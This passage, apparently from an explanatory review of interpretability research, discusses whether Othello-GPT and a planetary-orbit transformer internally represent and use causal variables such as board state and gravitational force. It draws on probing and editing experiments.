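The second row is especially informative because no game in the training data could have contained these positions. The edit also avoids the problem Sutter and colleagues found with flexible alignment maps, because the Othello probe was trained only to predict the board state, and nothing in that training made it likely that edits based on the probe would produce the right moves.

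#### How a probe can miss a feature the network uses

A probe can also fail to find a variable that the network uses. Li and colleagues found that linear probes for black, white and empty were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than probes on a random network, and concluded that the representation was nonlinear. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that the network represents the board linearly if each disc is labeled as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

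The arithmetic is simple. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when $m = tc$ equals 1. If the activations store $m$ along one direction, the colour is

$$c = tm,$$

which is a product, and a linear probe cannot compute it. When black is to move, $m$ and $c$ are equal, and when white is to move they are opposite, so over a whole game a linear probe sees almost no relation between them. The network's version makes sense for the task because the same rule then gives the legal moves for both players. The process that generated the data has black and white discs, but the computed feature is a disc's relation to the player.

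#### Does the network always rely on the board?

The evidence depends on the training data. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recall an earlier finding that a version of the network trained on real championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When a small fraction of the moves were replaced by other legal ones, this version produced mostly invalid games. They take this as a sign that a network can decode the board and choose legal moves almost perfectly while relying on memorised patterns in the moves. "Almost perfectly" is too strong for this version, since Li and colleagues found that its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time and that the best probe was wrong about 9.4% of the time. Still, with the same rules and architecture, only training on random games led the network to treat identical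 boards as the same.

Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on Othello-GPT that can tell whether a move in its input was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. They also found that the change in activations from one move to the next gives some indication of whether a move is illegal, with an area under the curve of 0.68. Nobody has yet shown that the network uses the directions they found, and they leave open whether changing the activations in these directions would make it play illegally.

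### Accurate orbits without the force law

The fourth premise is that the network relies on the cause itself. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this premise on simulated planets. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions generated with Newton's laws. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

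In the simulation, the gravitational force on each planet determines how its path bends, so force is one of the causes of the data. To test whether the transformer had learned to compute this force, it was trained further on a few examples of the correct force and then tested on other cases. If it already computed the force, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor even after it was trained on 1% of the true forces.

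They also gave the network force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of planets. One formula made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

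A program that searches for formulas will fit whatever errors it finds, and inaccurate predictions can produce a different formula each time, so the strange formulas do not show that the transformer applies strange laws. The poor force predictions are a more solid result, but they concern what the network does after further training and do not reveal what its activations contained. A nonlinear probe might still calculate the force from the activations, because the positions determine it.

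The network doesn't need the force to predict the orbits. Once a planet has completed one orbit, for example, a network could predict its next position from the planet's path on the previous orbit.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had not learned the force. They blame part of the failure on its input, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens with unrelated starting vectors. After training, a linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. They argue that a network without accurate positions cannot compute accurate distances, and so cannot compute forces. But they measured only the input vectors. The transformer predicted positions far more accurately than that, so its later layers probably had better information, perhaps in nonlinear form, which Liu and colleagues concede is possible.

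Their more interesting change was to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position $r_{i+1}$ depends on the last two positions and the acceleration $a_i$, which comes from the force:

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + a_i\,\Delta t^2.$$

A network that receives only the last few positions can hardly avoid computing the acceleration. With a long history, it can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues report that transformers with a long history learned to fit ellipses, while those with a short one learned representations of the force. They had also replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. So networks trained on the same physical process can differ in whether they compute a cause, and a theorem about the process alone could not predict whether a given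 network will.

#### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, trained the networks further on a small number of games with these labels, and tested them on other games. A network that relies on the board position should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. The transformer did so 70% of the time, compared with 71% for a copy that had not first learned to predict moves.

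They then trained networks to report the whole board. Even when the reported board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. They conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

This is harder to reconcile with the results of editing Othello-GPT, but both findings can be right. The edits show that the network uses discs to choose legal moves. Further training on a new task with few examples can draw on anything in the activations, including patterns in the moves that have nothing to do with the board. A network that uses a cause for one task may therefore not rely on it for the next.

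### Four combinations of recovery and use

A cause may or may not be decodable, and the network may or may not use the corresponding feature. Whether a cause is decodable depends on the type of probe, as the colours of the discs show, so the table gives two cases in which a probe fails but the network uses a related feature.

| Is the cause decodable? | Does the network use the feature? | Example | Test |
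|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The board in Othello-GPT | Edit one disc and check whether the predicted moves are legal on the new board |
| Yes | No | The feature for one missing expression in the arithmetic language | Fix the feature at different values and count the expressions that the network adds |
| Not by a linear probe | Yes, in another form | Black and white discs, which Othello-GPT codes as "mine" and "yours" | Probe for other codings of the same variable, then edit the one that works |
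| Not with certainty, by any probe | Yes, as evidence about the cause | A hidden bit that a network sees only through three unreliable readings | Copy the count of the readings from another run and check whether the prediction follows the count or the bit |
| Probably not by a simple probe | Apparently not | The gravitational force in the orbit network | Probe for the force and compare with an untrained network; train further on a few true forces and check new cases |
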